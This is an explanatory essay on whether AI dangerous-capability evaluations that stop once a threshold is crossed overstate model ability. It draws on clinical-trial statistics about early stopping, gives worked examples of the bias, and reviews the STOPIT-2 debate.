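# Do capability evaluations that stop at a threshold overstate what the model can do?

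## What a dangerous-capability evaluation reports, and what it means to stop one early

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help cause serious harm, for instance by guiding a beginner through making a biological weapon or by breaking into well-defended computer systems. Developers run these tests before releasing a new model, and often during training. Some tests involve people, as when novices attempt a simulation of part of an attack with and without the model's help. Others are automated, which makes them fast, but they often give an incomplete picture, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an overview of members' practices by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers.

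An automated evaluation is much like a school exam. The model attempts each task in a set once or several times, and the tester turns the results into a score, usually the percentage passed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model the company released in September 2026, includes a typical example, a set of 322 questions from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio about virology experiments that have gone wrong. Each question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and then lists four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. Astra scored 55.78%.

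Models don't respond the same way every time, so testers often allow several attempts at a task and then have to choose how to count the successes. The security firm Irregular gave Astra ten long hacking exercises called CyScenarioBench. Astra solved nine of the ten at least once, but Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that its average success rate was 59%. Both figures are valid, but they have different estimands (an estimand is the exact quantity a study is trying to estimate). The gap between them can be very wide. A model that solves a task on half of its attempts will solve it at least once in four tries about 94% of the time.

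When people ask what a model "can do", they often have a different quantity in mind, the best performance anyone could get out of it. Testers try to approach this through elicitation, which means drawing out as much as they can with better prompts, tools, more attempts or more computation, but they can't be sure they have reached it. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound, since further prompting, extra training or longer runs might bring out more. So a score could overestimate the success rate under the test's own conditions and still be lower than what a determined user would achieve. Anyone who claims that a test "overstates" a model's ability has to specify which quantity they mean.

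### From a score to a threshold

Most large developers have now published a safety policy, and most of those policies contain capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published safety policies, nine of which used capability thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish how they define and assess such thresholds.

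OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches "High" if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole engineering process for a biological threat without a human. Strong safeguards are required before release for a High model and during development for a Critical one, whatever the plans for release.

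These descriptions don't translate directly into test scores, so someone has to decide what result on which test would suggest that a model has reached the level. For Astra, OpenAI chose four tests of laboratory skill because it suspects that practical laboratory know-how is one of the main things novices lack. It gave each test an "indicative threshold". The threshold for the virology questions is based on the scores of 36 virologists, who averaged 22.1%. The expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%, which OpenAI rounded to 31% and used as a stand-in for the 80th percentile.

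| Test | Questions | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Published lab protocols (ProtocolQA) | 108 | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Unpublished lab protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 156 | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

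The last column counts refusals as successes, because Astra's training leads it to refuse some dangerous questions and a refusal might hide a correct answer. On the tacit-knowledge test, this adjustment moves Astra from well below the threshold to above it. With the adjustment, three of the four results are above their thresholds, and OpenAI concluded that it should "precautionarily" treat the model as High. It added that further studies with people in real laboratories might change this conclusion.

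Other developers leave more distance between the test and the threshold. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds", meant to warn when a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If a model sets off an alert, Google examines it more closely and might then add safeguards or, if the critical level still seems distant, revise the alert threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists capability thresholds and the protections that go with them, but says the company can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

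### The decision and the level

A test like the virology one produces a decision about whether the model crossed the threshold, and a level, which here is the reported 55.78%. The decision gets most of the attention because it triggers the safeguards, but people reuse the level afterwards.

They use levels to compare models. Irregular put Astra's 59% on CyScenarioBench next to the 27% of OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, and the 32-point gap is a claim about levels. They also use levels to follow trends and make forecasts, because nobody can work out a rate of progress from a list of yes-or-no results. Google says it may test more often, or move its alert thresholds, if the rate of progress suggests that its safety buffer has become too small.

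An error in the measured level may not change the decision. Astra's virology score would still be far above 31% if it were ten points lower. But an error of that size could seriously mislead a comparison between models. The Frontier Model Forum describes "relative capability assessments", in which a developer argues that a new model is acceptable because it performs about as well as an older one that already has adequate safeguards, and will get the same safeguards. If the older model's score was too high, a new model that is somewhat stronger, and measured accurately, could appear equal to it and be deployed with safeguards meant for a weaker model.

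Conversely, if a model's true success rate is close to the threshold, a small error can flip the decision while barely affecting a trend line across several years of models.

### Words for stopping early

Clinical trials have standard terms for stopping early, and these apply to model testing with little change. Suppose a tester splits 300 questions into three batches of 100, checks the running score after each batch, and decides in advance to stop as soon as that score is at least 31%. Each planned check at which testing may stop is an interim look. The stopping boundary is the score that triggers a stop, which here is 31 correct answers at the first look or 62 in total at the second. This is a group sequential design, a study that collects data in batches and may stop after any batch under a rule fixed in advance.

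A developer that can't say beforehand which evaluation will settle the question hasn't fixed a stopping boundary, even if it checks the results many times.

Suppose the model gets 36 of the first 100 questions right, and the tester stops and reports 36%. Trial statisticians call this the naive estimate, which is the success rate calculated as if the tester had always planned to ask 100 questions. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs I* (Robertson, Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues, 2021), a review of ways to correct such estimates, explains that the naive estimate tends to be biased in adaptive trials because it doesn't account for the opportunities to stop.

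Bias here means a systematic tendency for an estimate to miss the true value in one direction. A single estimate can be off by chance, so bias is measured as the average error over many hypothetical runs of the same design. Robertson and colleagues distinguish two kinds of bias, depending on which runs are averaged. Overall bias, which they call unconditional, is the average error across all runs, whether or not they stopped early. Conditional bias is the average error among only those runs that ended in a given way.

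A coin-tossing example shows how much the overall bias and the conditional bias can differ. Someone tosses a fair coin once, stops if it lands heads, and otherwise tosses it once more. They then report the percentage of tosses that landed heads. The true figure is 50%, but half of all runs end after one toss and give a report of 100%. A quarter go tails, heads and give 50%, and the remaining quarter go tails, tails and give 0%. The average report is 62.5%, so the overall bias is 12.5 percentage points upward. The conditional bias is 50 points upward among runs that stopped after one toss and 25 points downward among runs that went on to a second, where the average report is 25%.

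Which of these numbers matters depends on who is using them. Someone who reads a single result, and knows that the test stopped early, has good reason to care about the conditional figure. An institute that tests hundreds of models with one design and publishes every result might care more about the overall one. Correcting for either bias tends to make the estimate less precise, as Robertson and colleagues point out.

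### Four ways to stop at a crossing

The case of the tester with three batches of questions is the closest match to a clinical trial. The tester runs one model on one set of tasks, stops when the running score reaches the boundary, and leaves any remaining tasks unused.

Testing can also end at the first success on one task. This is natural in cybersecurity, where the question is often whether a model can do something at all. OpenAI's specialists set Astra to attack a widely used browser, without giving it any of their own ideas, and according to the OpenAI system card it had a working attack after 29 hours. The specialists could have stopped there, but they found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours.

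Some scoring rules give testers little reason to continue past the threshold. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 known browser-engine flaws, Astra got five attempts at each flaw. One attempt that achieved full control earned all the credit for that flaw, so the remaining attempts couldn't change the score. A tester short of time or money could skip them, but would then know less about how often the model succeeds.

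A third possibility arises during training, when developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals. Google says it manages risk on various checkpoints or versions of a model, both before and after deployment, and Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 repeatedly while training it. A developer might stop at the first checkpoint that scores above the threshold and report that score. The interim looks would then examine a series of related models with somewhat different abilities, whereas those in a clinical trial examine the same treatment each time.

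Finally, a developer can adopt the safeguards without settling whether the model passed the threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, reported that, given early results, the company could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. OpenAI immediately tightened security and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's expanded monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

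OpenAI kept testing after all that, although a developer might reasonably have stopped there because the exact answer no longer mattered much. It built a new set of 20 recently disclosed browser-engine flaws, because it worried that the older ones were in Astra's training data, and it also ran the specialist-led tests. On September 1, more than three weeks after taking the precaution, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold.

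Medical trials that stop early because a treatment looks good tend to overstate how well it works, although researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. Do AI evaluations that stop early also overstate what a model can do? If so, does this happen when a tester cuts a task set short, when a tester stops attempting a task after one success, when a developer reports the first model snapshot to cross the threshold, or when a developer adds safeguards before establishing whether the model has the dangerous capability?

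## A twenty-task evaluation that stops at seven passes: where the overestimate comes from

Stopping a task set early is the easiest of these cases to calculate exactly, because a small invented example needs only the arithmetic of coin tosses. In this example, a tester has twenty pass-or-fail tasks and takes one interim look at the results, after ten. The stopping boundary is seven passes. If the model has passed seven or more, the tester stops and reports the pass rate out of ten. Otherwise the tester runs the other ten tasks and reports the pass rate out of twenty.

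Suppose the model's true pass rate is 50% and its result on one task doesn't affect the next. The first ten results can then form 1,024 equally likely sequences of passes and failures. Of these, 120 contain exactly seven passes, 45 contain eight, 10 contain nine and 1 contains ten. The test therefore stops early in 176 of the 1,024 sequences, or 17.2% of runs.

The reported scores for those runs are 70%, 80%, 90% or 100%. The average, weighted by the number of sequences with each score, is (120 × 70 + 45 × 80 + 10 × 90 + 1 × 100) / 176, or 73.9%.

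The other 848 sequences contain six passes or fewer each. The 1,024 sequences contain 5,120 passes in total, and the ones that stop early account for 1,300 of them, so these 848 contain 3,820, or about 4.5 each. The second ten tasks add five passes on average. A run that continues therefore averages about 9.5 passes out of twenty, for a reported score of about 47.5%.

Weighting the two averages by how often they occur gives 52.1%. The estimate is about two points too high on average across all runs, but almost 24 points too high on average among runs that stopped early.

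For other true pass rates, the sequences are not equally likely. If the rate is p, the chance of exactly k passes in ten is the number of sequences with k passes times pᵏ(1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ. The rest of the calculation is the same.

| True pass rate | Runs that stop early | Average report if stopped early | Average report if continued | Average report overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.1% | 71.6% (+41.6) | 29.8% (−0.2) | 30.2% (+0.2) |
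| 50% | 17.2% | 73.9% (+23.9) | 47.5% (−2.5) | 52.1% (+2.1) |
| 70% | 65.0% | 78.6% (+8.6) | 62.0% (−8.0) | 72.8% (+2.8) |

The error in the top row is huge but rare, since a 30% model gets seven passes in its first ten tasks about once in 94 runs. A reader who sees a single report of 70% can't tell which row it came from, and the likely size of the error depends on the true pass rates of the models people test. If those models were split equally among the three rates in the table, reports from early stops would be too high by about 12 points on average.

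If the capability threshold is a true pass rate of 70%, every early stop in the table's first two rows is a false alarm. In the last row, the model has crossed the threshold, so every early stop is correct, but the reported level is still too high.

### Why the good luck stays in

Suppose the tester always runs all twenty tasks but ignores the second ten if the first ten include at least seven passes. The pass rate over all twenty has no bias. After seven passes in the first ten, the second ten would add five on average, so the full rate would average 60%, but the tester reports 70%. After eight passes, the full rate would average 65%, but the tester reports 80%. Across all the early stops, the reported rate averages 73.9%, while the full rate would average 61.9%. This average gap of 12 points applies only to the 17.2% of runs that stop early, which gives the overall bias of two points. In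 the other runs the tester reports the full rate, so they add nothing to the bias.

The first ten results contain some luck, good or bad. If the luck is bad, the tester collects more data, and those ten results make up only half of the final score. If the luck is good enough, the tester stops, and they make up the whole score. *Unbiased estimation for response adaptive clinical trials* (Bowden and Trippa, 2015) describes the same asymmetry in medical trials, where a result that is high or low by chance is sometimes not followed by enough data to bring it back towards the truth.

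The general formula follows from the same comparison. Call the size of the first batch n1, the maximum number of tasks n2 and the true pass rate p. Let S be the chance of stopping early, and let A be the expected first-batch pass rate counted only on stopping runs, with every other run counted as zero. Then:

overall bias = (1 − n1/n2) × (A − p × S)

For the 50% model, A is 12.7%, S is 17.2% and half the tasks are still unused at the look. The overall bias is ½ × (12.7 − 8.6), or about 2.1 points. Dividing only the bracketed difference by S gives the conditional bias, 23.9 points.

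With pass/fail tasks and a boundary of c passes, the bracket simplifies to (c/n1) × (1 − p) × the chance of exactly c passes in the first batch. The overall bias is therefore large only if the first batch often lands exactly on the boundary, which makes the bias much easier to predict. In the twenty-task test, the bias peaks at 3.1 points, for a model with a true pass rate of about 64%.

*Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* (Robertson, Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues, 2022) gives Emerson's corresponding formula for results that follow a bell curve. It multiplies the same first factor, the share of the information still to come, by the height of the bell curve at the boundary and by a term that shrinks as the first batch grows.

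### What changes the size

The next table keeps the true rate at 50% and changes the design. The boundary is the number of passes needed at the look.

| First batch and maximum | Boundary | Runs that stop early | Conditional bias after an early stop | Overall bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 7 | 17.2% | +23.9 | +2.1 |
| 10 of 20 | 6 | 37.7% | +16.3 | +3.1 |
| 10 of 20 | 9 | 1.1% | +40.9 | +0.2 |
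| 5 of 20 | 4 | 18.8% | +33.3 | +4.7 |
| 15 of 20 | 10 | 15.1% | +20.2 | +0.8 |
| 10 of 100 | 7 | 17.2% | +23.9 | +3.7 |
| 100 of 200 | 55 | 18.4% | +7.2 | +0.7 |

Raising the boundary from six to nine increases the bias among runs that stop early but reduces the average bias across all runs. Stopping now takes extraordinary luck, so the results of stopped runs are further from the truth, but there are too few of them to change the overall average much. A developer could therefore accurately describe a strict boundary as nearly unbiased, even though an early-stopped result could be off by 40 points.

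The overall bias also shrinks when the look comes later. It falls from 4.7 points with a look after five of the twenty tasks to 0.8 with a look after fifteen, although the designs that look after five, ten and fifteen tasks all stop in roughly 15% to 19% of runs. A later look uses more data and leaves fewer tasks to skip. Extending the maximum to 100 tasks raises the overall bias to 3.7 points but doesn't change the conditional bias after an early stop, since runs that stop early never reach the added tasks.

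Batch size has the most predictable effect. With ten times as many tasks and about the same chance of stopping, both biases shrink by a factor of a little over three, roughly the square root of ten. Robertson and colleagues found a similar pattern in trials of 40, 100 and 620 patients with one interim analysis halfway through. The overestimate after an early stop was largest in the smallest trials, and the overall bias, though small, was also most noticeable there.

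The size of the overestimate also depends on how far the model's true rate is from the boundary. Runs almost never stop early when the true rate is far below the boundary, and when it is far above, nearly all of them do, so the runs that stop aren't a lucky selection. The twenty-task test would overstate a true rate of 95% by less than a tenth of a percentage point. GPT-6 Astra's virology result is also far above the boundary. If its true rate is near the 56% it scored, a tester who stopped after 100 questions because the score had passed 31% would have introduced practically no bias. The estimate would just have been less precise, with a typical chance error of about five points instead of three.

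Stopping early cuts the twenty-task test to 13.5 tasks on average for a 70% model. But the designs that save the most also tend to give the least accurate estimates, as Bowden and Wason (2012) found for medical trials with pass/fail outcomes in *Identifying combined design and analysis procedures in two-stage trials*. In one group of designs, the one that used the fewest patients needed 17.6 on average if the treatment was no better than the standard one, and its estimates had a typical error of about 13 points if the treatment worked as hoped. A design that needed 22.9 patients had a typical error of about 9 points. Both errors are for estimates already corrected for bias.

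### Stopping because the score is low

A tester might also give up on a model that is doing badly. Suppose testing stops after ten tasks if the model passes three or fewer. For a model with a true pass rate of 50%, this is the original test with passes and failures swapped, so 17.2% of runs stop early, those runs score 26.1% on average, and the overall average is 47.9%. The average falls below 50% because an unlucky run stops with its low score, while a lucky run continues for ten more tasks, which tend to pull its score back toward 50%.

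Small trials of new cancer drugs often use this rule. In a Simon two-stage design, doctors treat a first group of patients and stop if too few respond. Bowden and Trippa give an example with 13 patients in the first group and 34 in total, in which the trial continues only if at least four of the 13 respond. If the drug's true response rate is 30%, the formula above gives an average reported rate of 26.9%.

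Porcher and Desseaux (2012), in *What inference for two-stage phase II trials?*, calculated the bias of the plain response rate for a range of realistic two-stage trials. The rate was too low on average, but by less than two points. Among trials that continued to the second group, it was too high. When the second group was slightly smaller or larger than planned, the excess in these trials averaged 3.8 points for drugs with a response rate too low to be of interest and 0.4 points for drugs that worked as hoped.

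If the tester uses both rules and stops at seven or more passes or at three or fewer, the overall bias for a 50% model is exactly zero, but only because the errors cancel. If two models with the same true rate of 50% stop at opposite boundaries, their reported rates will differ by 48 points on average.

### When the direction is certain

The upward bias extends beyond the twenty-task test, with its single look and convenient boundary. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019) proved a more general result in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* Their condition concerns the full list of results the model would get if testing went on forever. If changing one failure on that list to a pass, and nothing else, can make the test stop sooner but never later, then the overall bias of the plain average is upward or zero.

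This holds for graded scores as well as for passes and failures, and for any number of looks. The boundary can be different at each look, and the true rate can be above or below it. The theorem assumes that the results are independent draws with the same average, which isn't true of tasks sorted from easy to hard. If the evaluation stops after the model passes seven of the ten easiest tasks, the model will look better than it is even if luck plays no part.

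Shin and colleagues also give an exact expression for the size:

overall bias = −(covariance of the reported rate and the number of tasks) / (average number of tasks)

Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. In the twenty-task test, higher reported scores tend to come from shorter runs, so the covariance is negative and the bias is positive. For the 50% model, the covariance is −0.375 and the average run has 18.3 tasks, which again gives a bias of 2.1 points.

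The proof relies on the fact that the average number of passes equals p times the average number of tasks, as long as the tester decides when to stop using only results already in hand. Someone who ran this test a thousand times on the 50% model would give it about 18,280 tasks and see about 9,140 passes, so the pass rate across all the tasks would still be about 50%. The overall bias appears when people average the reports and give a ten-task report the same weight as a twenty-task one.

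Pooling doesn't help someone reading a single report, who has only one run. In *On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas (2020) worked out the direction of the bias given how a run ended. In a test with an upper boundary and a maximum length, the average is too high among runs that cross the boundary and too low among runs that reach the maximum without crossing. If the test has both an upper and a lower boundary, the average is biased toward what they call "the direction of decision", meaning too high among runs that cross the upper boundary and too low among runs that cross the lower one.

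When a run never crosses the stopping boundary, its score tends to be lower than the model's true rate. In the twenty-task test, a model with a true rate of 70% that misses the boundary scores 62.0% on average. Someone who has learned that these designs overestimate capability might wrongly assume that the true rate is even lower than that score. For a safety team, underestimating could be the more dangerous error, since it makes a capable model look eight points weaker than it is.

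### How the bias fades

Berckmoes, Ivanova and Molenberghs (2017) showed in *On the sample mean after a group sequential trial* that, if the number of looks stays fixed as studies grow, the overall bias shrinks at least as fast as one divided by the square root of the first batch's size. They assumed results that follow a bell curve and allowed almost any stopping rule based on the running total at each look.

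No general guarantee could promise that the bias shrinks faster than the square root of the first batch's size grows, because in one case it shrinks at exactly that rate. In that case, the true average is zero, and the running total is checked once, halfway through, and the study stops if it is zero or more. The overall bias is about 0.2 standard deviations divided by the square root of the first batch's size. For pass/fail tasks with a pass rate near 50%, one standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so the bias is roughly 3.2 points for a first batch of ten, 1 point for a hundred and 0.3 points for a thousand. The exact coin-toss calculation for a first batch of ten, with a boundary of five passes, gives 3.1 points.

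In their simulations, looking earlier increased the bias. They planned for 400 observations and stopped at a look if the running average was negative. The true average was zero, exactly on the stopping boundary. One look at 200 observations gave a downward bias of 0.013 standard deviations. Three looks at 100, 200 and 300 gave 0.031, and three looks at 50, 100 and 150 gave 0.057. On pass/fail tasks with a pass rate near 50%, these biases would be about 0.6, 1.6 and 2.9 percentage points. When the true average was a full standard deviation above the boundary, the stopping rule made no visible difference.

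Berckmoes and colleagues concluded that the ordinary average is safe in many realistic cases, provided the first look at the results doesn't come too early. In a follow-up, *On asymptotic normality in estimation after a group sequential trial* (2018), they argued that the ordinary confidence intervals are often safe too. They are wary of some corrections, though, and *Conditional bias reduction can be dangerous* (2018) gives a simple two-batch example in which a popular corrected estimate has an infinite average error.

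That reassurance applies to the overall bias, but the conditional bias doesn't always shrink with it. If the true rate and the boundary are both 70%, increasing the batch size from ten to a hundred cuts the conditional bias after an early stop from 8.6 points to 3.3. But if the true rate is 50%, any run that stops early has a measured pass rate of at least 70%, so the error is at least 20 points however large the batches are. Larger batches do make such a stop very unlikely, at about one run in 25,000 with a first batch of a hundred.

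Many dangerous-capability tests are much smaller than that. Irregular's CyScenarioBench has ten exercises, and OpenAI's newer set of browser flaws has twenty. Suppose a tester checked the results after five of ten equally hard exercises and stopped if the model had solved at least four. If the model's true success rate were 50%, the tester would stop early in 19% of runs, and the average score in those runs would be 83%.

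## Clinical trials stopped early for benefit: the STOPIT-2 review and the dispute over it

Medical researchers have looked for the same overestimate in real trials. It is much harder to measure there because nobody knows a drug's true effect, whereas the model's true pass rate in the twenty-task example was fixed in advance. To show that the result of a trial stopped early is an overestimate, researchers need something to compare it with, and much of the dispute is over what that should be.

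Most of these trials give one group of patients a treatment, give a control group a placebo or an older treatment, and count events such as heart attacks or deaths. The relative risk is the treated group's risk divided by the control group's. A relative risk of 0.8 means the treatment cut the risk by 20%, so if a trial exaggerates the benefit, its relative risk is too low. A committee often checks the results during the trial. If the treatment is clearly working, the committee has an ethical reason to stop the trial, because the control group is still not getting the treatment.

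*Randomized trials stopped early for benefit* (Montori, Devereaux and colleagues, 2005) reviewed 143 such trials. The median trial stopped after 66 events, and the median relative risk was 0.53, a reduction in risk of almost half. Montori and colleagues considered effects this large implausible, and the trials with the fewest events tended to report the largest ones. But a large effect is also a good reason to stop a trial, so some of these treatments may really have been that effective.

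### How STOPIT-2 matched the trials

The STOPIT-2 study, *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010), supplied the missing comparison between trials stopped early for benefit and trials of the same medical question that were not stopped early for benefit.

The STOPIT-2 team began with 195 stopped trials and searched for systematic reviews, which are papers that gather all the trials on a question. They found reviews for 79 questions, containing 2,488 trials, of which 22 had also stopped early. Pairs of clinicians judged whether each of the others was similar enough to its stopped counterpart, without seeing the results, so that they couldn't pick trials that would produce a gap. The team excluded 2,012 trials that differed too much or weren't clearly randomized, and another 30 that lacked the numbers needed to calculate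 a relative risk. That left 91 stopped trials and 424 unstopped ones, on 63 questions.

For each question, Bassler and colleagues combined the unstopped trials into one relative risk, giving more weight to the more precise trials. They then divided the stopped trials' relative risk by the unstopped trials' relative risk. A ratio of 1 means the treatment effect was the same in both kinds of trial, and a ratio below 1 means the treatment looked better in the stopped trials. The ratio was 1 or lower for 55 of the 63 questions, and the weighted average was 0.71 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.77).

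If the unstopped trials of a treatment show a relative risk of 0.8, a ratio of 0.71 implies a relative risk of about 0.57 in the stopped trials. The apparent reduction in risk grows from 20% to 43%. The exaggeration is proportionally smaller for a stronger treatment. A 50% reduction in the unstopped trials would correspond to a reduction of about 64% in the stopped ones.

Bassler and colleagues also tested other explanations for the gap. The ratio was similar whether the stopped trials came early or late in the sequence of studies (0.74 and 0.68), so the gap is unlikely to come from early trials enrolling patients who respond unusually well. Poor matching is also an unlikely cause, because in a model that adjusted for trial quality the ratio was 0.64 for the closest matches and 0.69 for the loosest. Having a formal stopping rule made no clear difference once they accounted for the number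 of events. This fits the arithmetic of the twenty-task test, where the tester followed a rule fixed in advance and the early stops still produced scores that were too high.

### The number of events

The number of events was the best predictor of the gap. In Bassler and colleagues' model, adding 500 events to a stopped trial would raise the ratio from 0.71 to 0.78, and adding about 1,700 would raise it to 1.

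They also published separate averages for small, medium and large trials, which make the pattern look steeper than it is. The averages come from three shaded areas on a chart, each covering a range of ratios as well as a range of events. The area for trials with fewer than 200 events, for instance, includes only questions with a ratio below 0.5. Choosing questions by their ratio and then averaging the ratio exaggerates the result. The study lists the ratio for every question, so the averages can be recalculated with all 63 included.

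| Events in the stopped trials | Published ratio | Questions behind the published ratio | Ratio with every question included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 200 | 0.37 | 19 of 46 | about 0.63 |
| 200 to 500 | 0.65 | 3 of 12 | about 0.77 |
| More than 500 | 0.88 | 3 of 5 | about 0.89 |

The gap still shrinks as the number of events grows. But a ratio of 0.37 would turn a 20% reduction in risk into a 70% reduction, while a ratio of 0.63 would turn it into a reduction of about 50%. The estimate for the largest trials hardly changes, although it is based on only five questions.

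### A million simulated trials

A simulation avoids the problem of comparison because the programmer chooses the true effect. Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million trials modelled on a real trial of low-intensity warfarin against a placebo for preventing repeat blood clots. They chose it because it was typical of the trials that Montori and colleagues had found. That trial followed 508 patients for an average of 2.1 years and recorded 7.2 events per 100 person-years in the control group. Liu and Garrison varied these three numbers at random across the simulated trials.

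The simulation also required an assumption about how well new drugs really work, so four physicians and four pharmacists with experience reviewing drugs agreed on a rough distribution. Half of the drugs would do nothing, and 39% would cut the risk by about 15%, as aspirin does. Another 5% would cut it by about 35%, as statins do, and 1% would cut it by about 60%. The remaining 5% would increase the risk by about 20%. The simulation added some random variation around each figure.

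Each trial had one interim analysis and stopped early if the benefit passed a standard threshold, which a useless drug would pass by luck about once in 370 trials. Of all the trials, 47,174 (4.7%) stopped early. In the median stopped trial, the measured reduction in risk was 14.9 percentage points larger than the true one, and nine out of ten stopped trials overestimated the benefit. They were rarely wrong about the direction of the effect, however, as the drug was actually harmful in fewer than 1% of them.

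Liu and Garrison then ran similar trials to their planned end with no interim analyses. Among those that found a statistically significant benefit, the median overestimate was 5.3 points. So part of the exaggeration comes from looking only at successful trials, and it would occur even if no trial stopped early. In simulated trials modelled on SPRINT, a blood-pressure study with more than 9,000 patients, the median overestimate after an early stop was only 2.3 points.

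The median overestimate stayed around 15 points across the usual range of thresholds and was still 11.1 points at an extremely strict one. In the twenty-task test, a stricter boundary instead increased the overestimate after an early stop, but that calculation held the model's true pass rate at 50%. Liu and Garrison's drugs differ in how well they work, and a strict threshold probably filters out more of the weak ones, which need the most luck to pass.

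They recommend waiting for at least 250 events, which kept the typical overestimate below 5 points whether or not a trial stopped early. This applies to trials of common treatments to prevent cardiovascular disease, and they say a "long-shot" treatment would need more events. The median overestimate after an early stop rose to 23.9 points when they assumed that fewer drugs work, but barely changed under more generous assumptions.

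250 events in a trial aren't directly equivalent to 250 tasks in a capability test, because a trial estimates the difference between two groups, often from few events among many patients, while a capability test usually estimates a single pass rate. Prior expectations matter in both, though. If testers expect few models to have a dangerous ability, a surprisingly high score from a short test is more likely to be luck.

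### The objections

In July 2010, *JAMA*, which had published STOPIT-2, printed four critical letters under the title *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit*. Berry, Carlin and Connor (2010) objected to how the study grouped trials, since a trial ends up in the stopped group because its results are good. They compared this to waiting until the end of a trial, moving the patients who did well into the treatment group and those who did badly into the control group, and then announcing that the treatment works.

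Goodman, Berry and Wittes (2010) made a similar argument and called the gap "both predictable and uninformative". Results from trials of the same treatment differ by chance, and the trials with the largest effects are the most likely to stop early, so the stopped trials will always look better than the rest. The three also argued that bias is a property of a study procedure and can't logically apply to a subset of its results, and that the bias from early stopping is negligible when averaged over all the results.

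Unstopped trials are also a flawed baseline, because those that could have stopped early but didn't tend to underestimate the effect. In the twenty-task test, a model with a true pass rate of 70% averages 78.6% when the test stops early and 62.0% when it continues. The gap is 16.6 points, almost double the true overestimate of 8.6. For a model with a true pass rate of 50%, the test stops early much less often, and the gap of 26.4 points is close to the true overestimate of 23.9.

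The error in STOPIT-2 is probably closer to the second case. Only 55 of the 424 unstopped trials reported having a stopping rule, and a trial that would have continued whatever its results can't be biased downward in this way. Some trials may have had unreported rules, but this bias is unlikely to make the results of the unstopped trials as a group far too low.

In the third letter, Korn, Freidlin and Mooney (2010) of the US National Cancer Institute questioned some of the matches. One stopped trial tested the drug trastuzumab in women who had just had surgery for breast cancer. STOPIT-2 compared it with three unstopped trials, but two of these involved women whose cancer had already spread. The only comparable trial found a slightly larger benefit than the stopped one. Korn and his colleagues also pointed to a trial in oesophageal cancer that stopped with only 90 patients. Three years later,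 30% of those who got both chemotherapy and radiotherapy were alive, compared with none of those who got radiotherapy alone.

Korn, Freidlin and Mooney had already looked in 2009 at cancer trials that stopped or reported early, and found that the results seldom changed much with further follow-up. A simulation by Freidlin and Korn suggested the same for treatments with large true effects. Bassler and colleagues replied in STOPIT-2 that this doesn't cover treatments with small effects or none. Judging a stopped trial by its own later results is also a problem because the lucky early data are still in the total. In the twenty-task test, running the other ten tasks after an early stop would remove only half of the overestimate.

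Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming (2010) agreed that stopped trials tend to overestimate the benefit. They called the bias modest and said that existing statistical methods could easily correct it, so it should have little influence on whether to stop. They saw serious ethical problems in continuing to assign patients to the control group just for a more precise estimate when a treatment clearly saves lives. The same reasoning supports adding safeguards as soon as a model crosses a threshold, and a developer can do so without treating the measured score as accurate.

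### The reply, and what each side was measuring

In their reply, Guyatt, Bassler and Montori (2010) accepted that trials that had stopping rules but were not stopped early would slightly underestimate the effect. But they argued that other errors inflate it. Journals are more likely to publish positive results, and an apparent success can have a "freezing effect", where researchers never run the later trials that might have corrected it. On the cancer trials, they noted that the ratio for all the blood disease and cancer studies in their review was 0.75, close to the overall figure.

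They also pointed to a second comparison from their original study, which measured the stopped trials against all the trials on each question, including the stopped ones. Goodman had previously endorsed this approach, and it gave a ratio of 0.85. Under the first comparison, where the ratio was 0.71, a relative risk of 0.8 in the unstopped trials corresponds to 0.57 in the stopped trials, a 43% reduction in risk. Under the second, a relative risk of 0.8 in all the trials combined corresponds to 0.68 in the stopped trials, a 32% reduction.

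The second comparison has its own flaw, because it judges the stopped trials against a combined figure that includes them. For eight of the 63 questions, the stopped trials had recorded more events than all the unstopped trials together. If the stopped trials' results were exaggerated, the combined figure would be too, and the gap would look smaller than it should. Guyatt, Bassler and Montori said the best figure could be 0.71, 0.85 or something in between, and that the overestimate was substantial in any case.

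Much of the argument comes from the difference between overall and conditional bias. Goodman, Berry and Wittes are right that the overall bias is usually small. STOPIT-2 tried to measure the conditional bias, which is more than ten times as large for a 50% model in the twenty-task test. Goodman and his co-authors prefer not to call this bias, but a doctor reading the report of a stopped trial still has to decide how much to trust its result.

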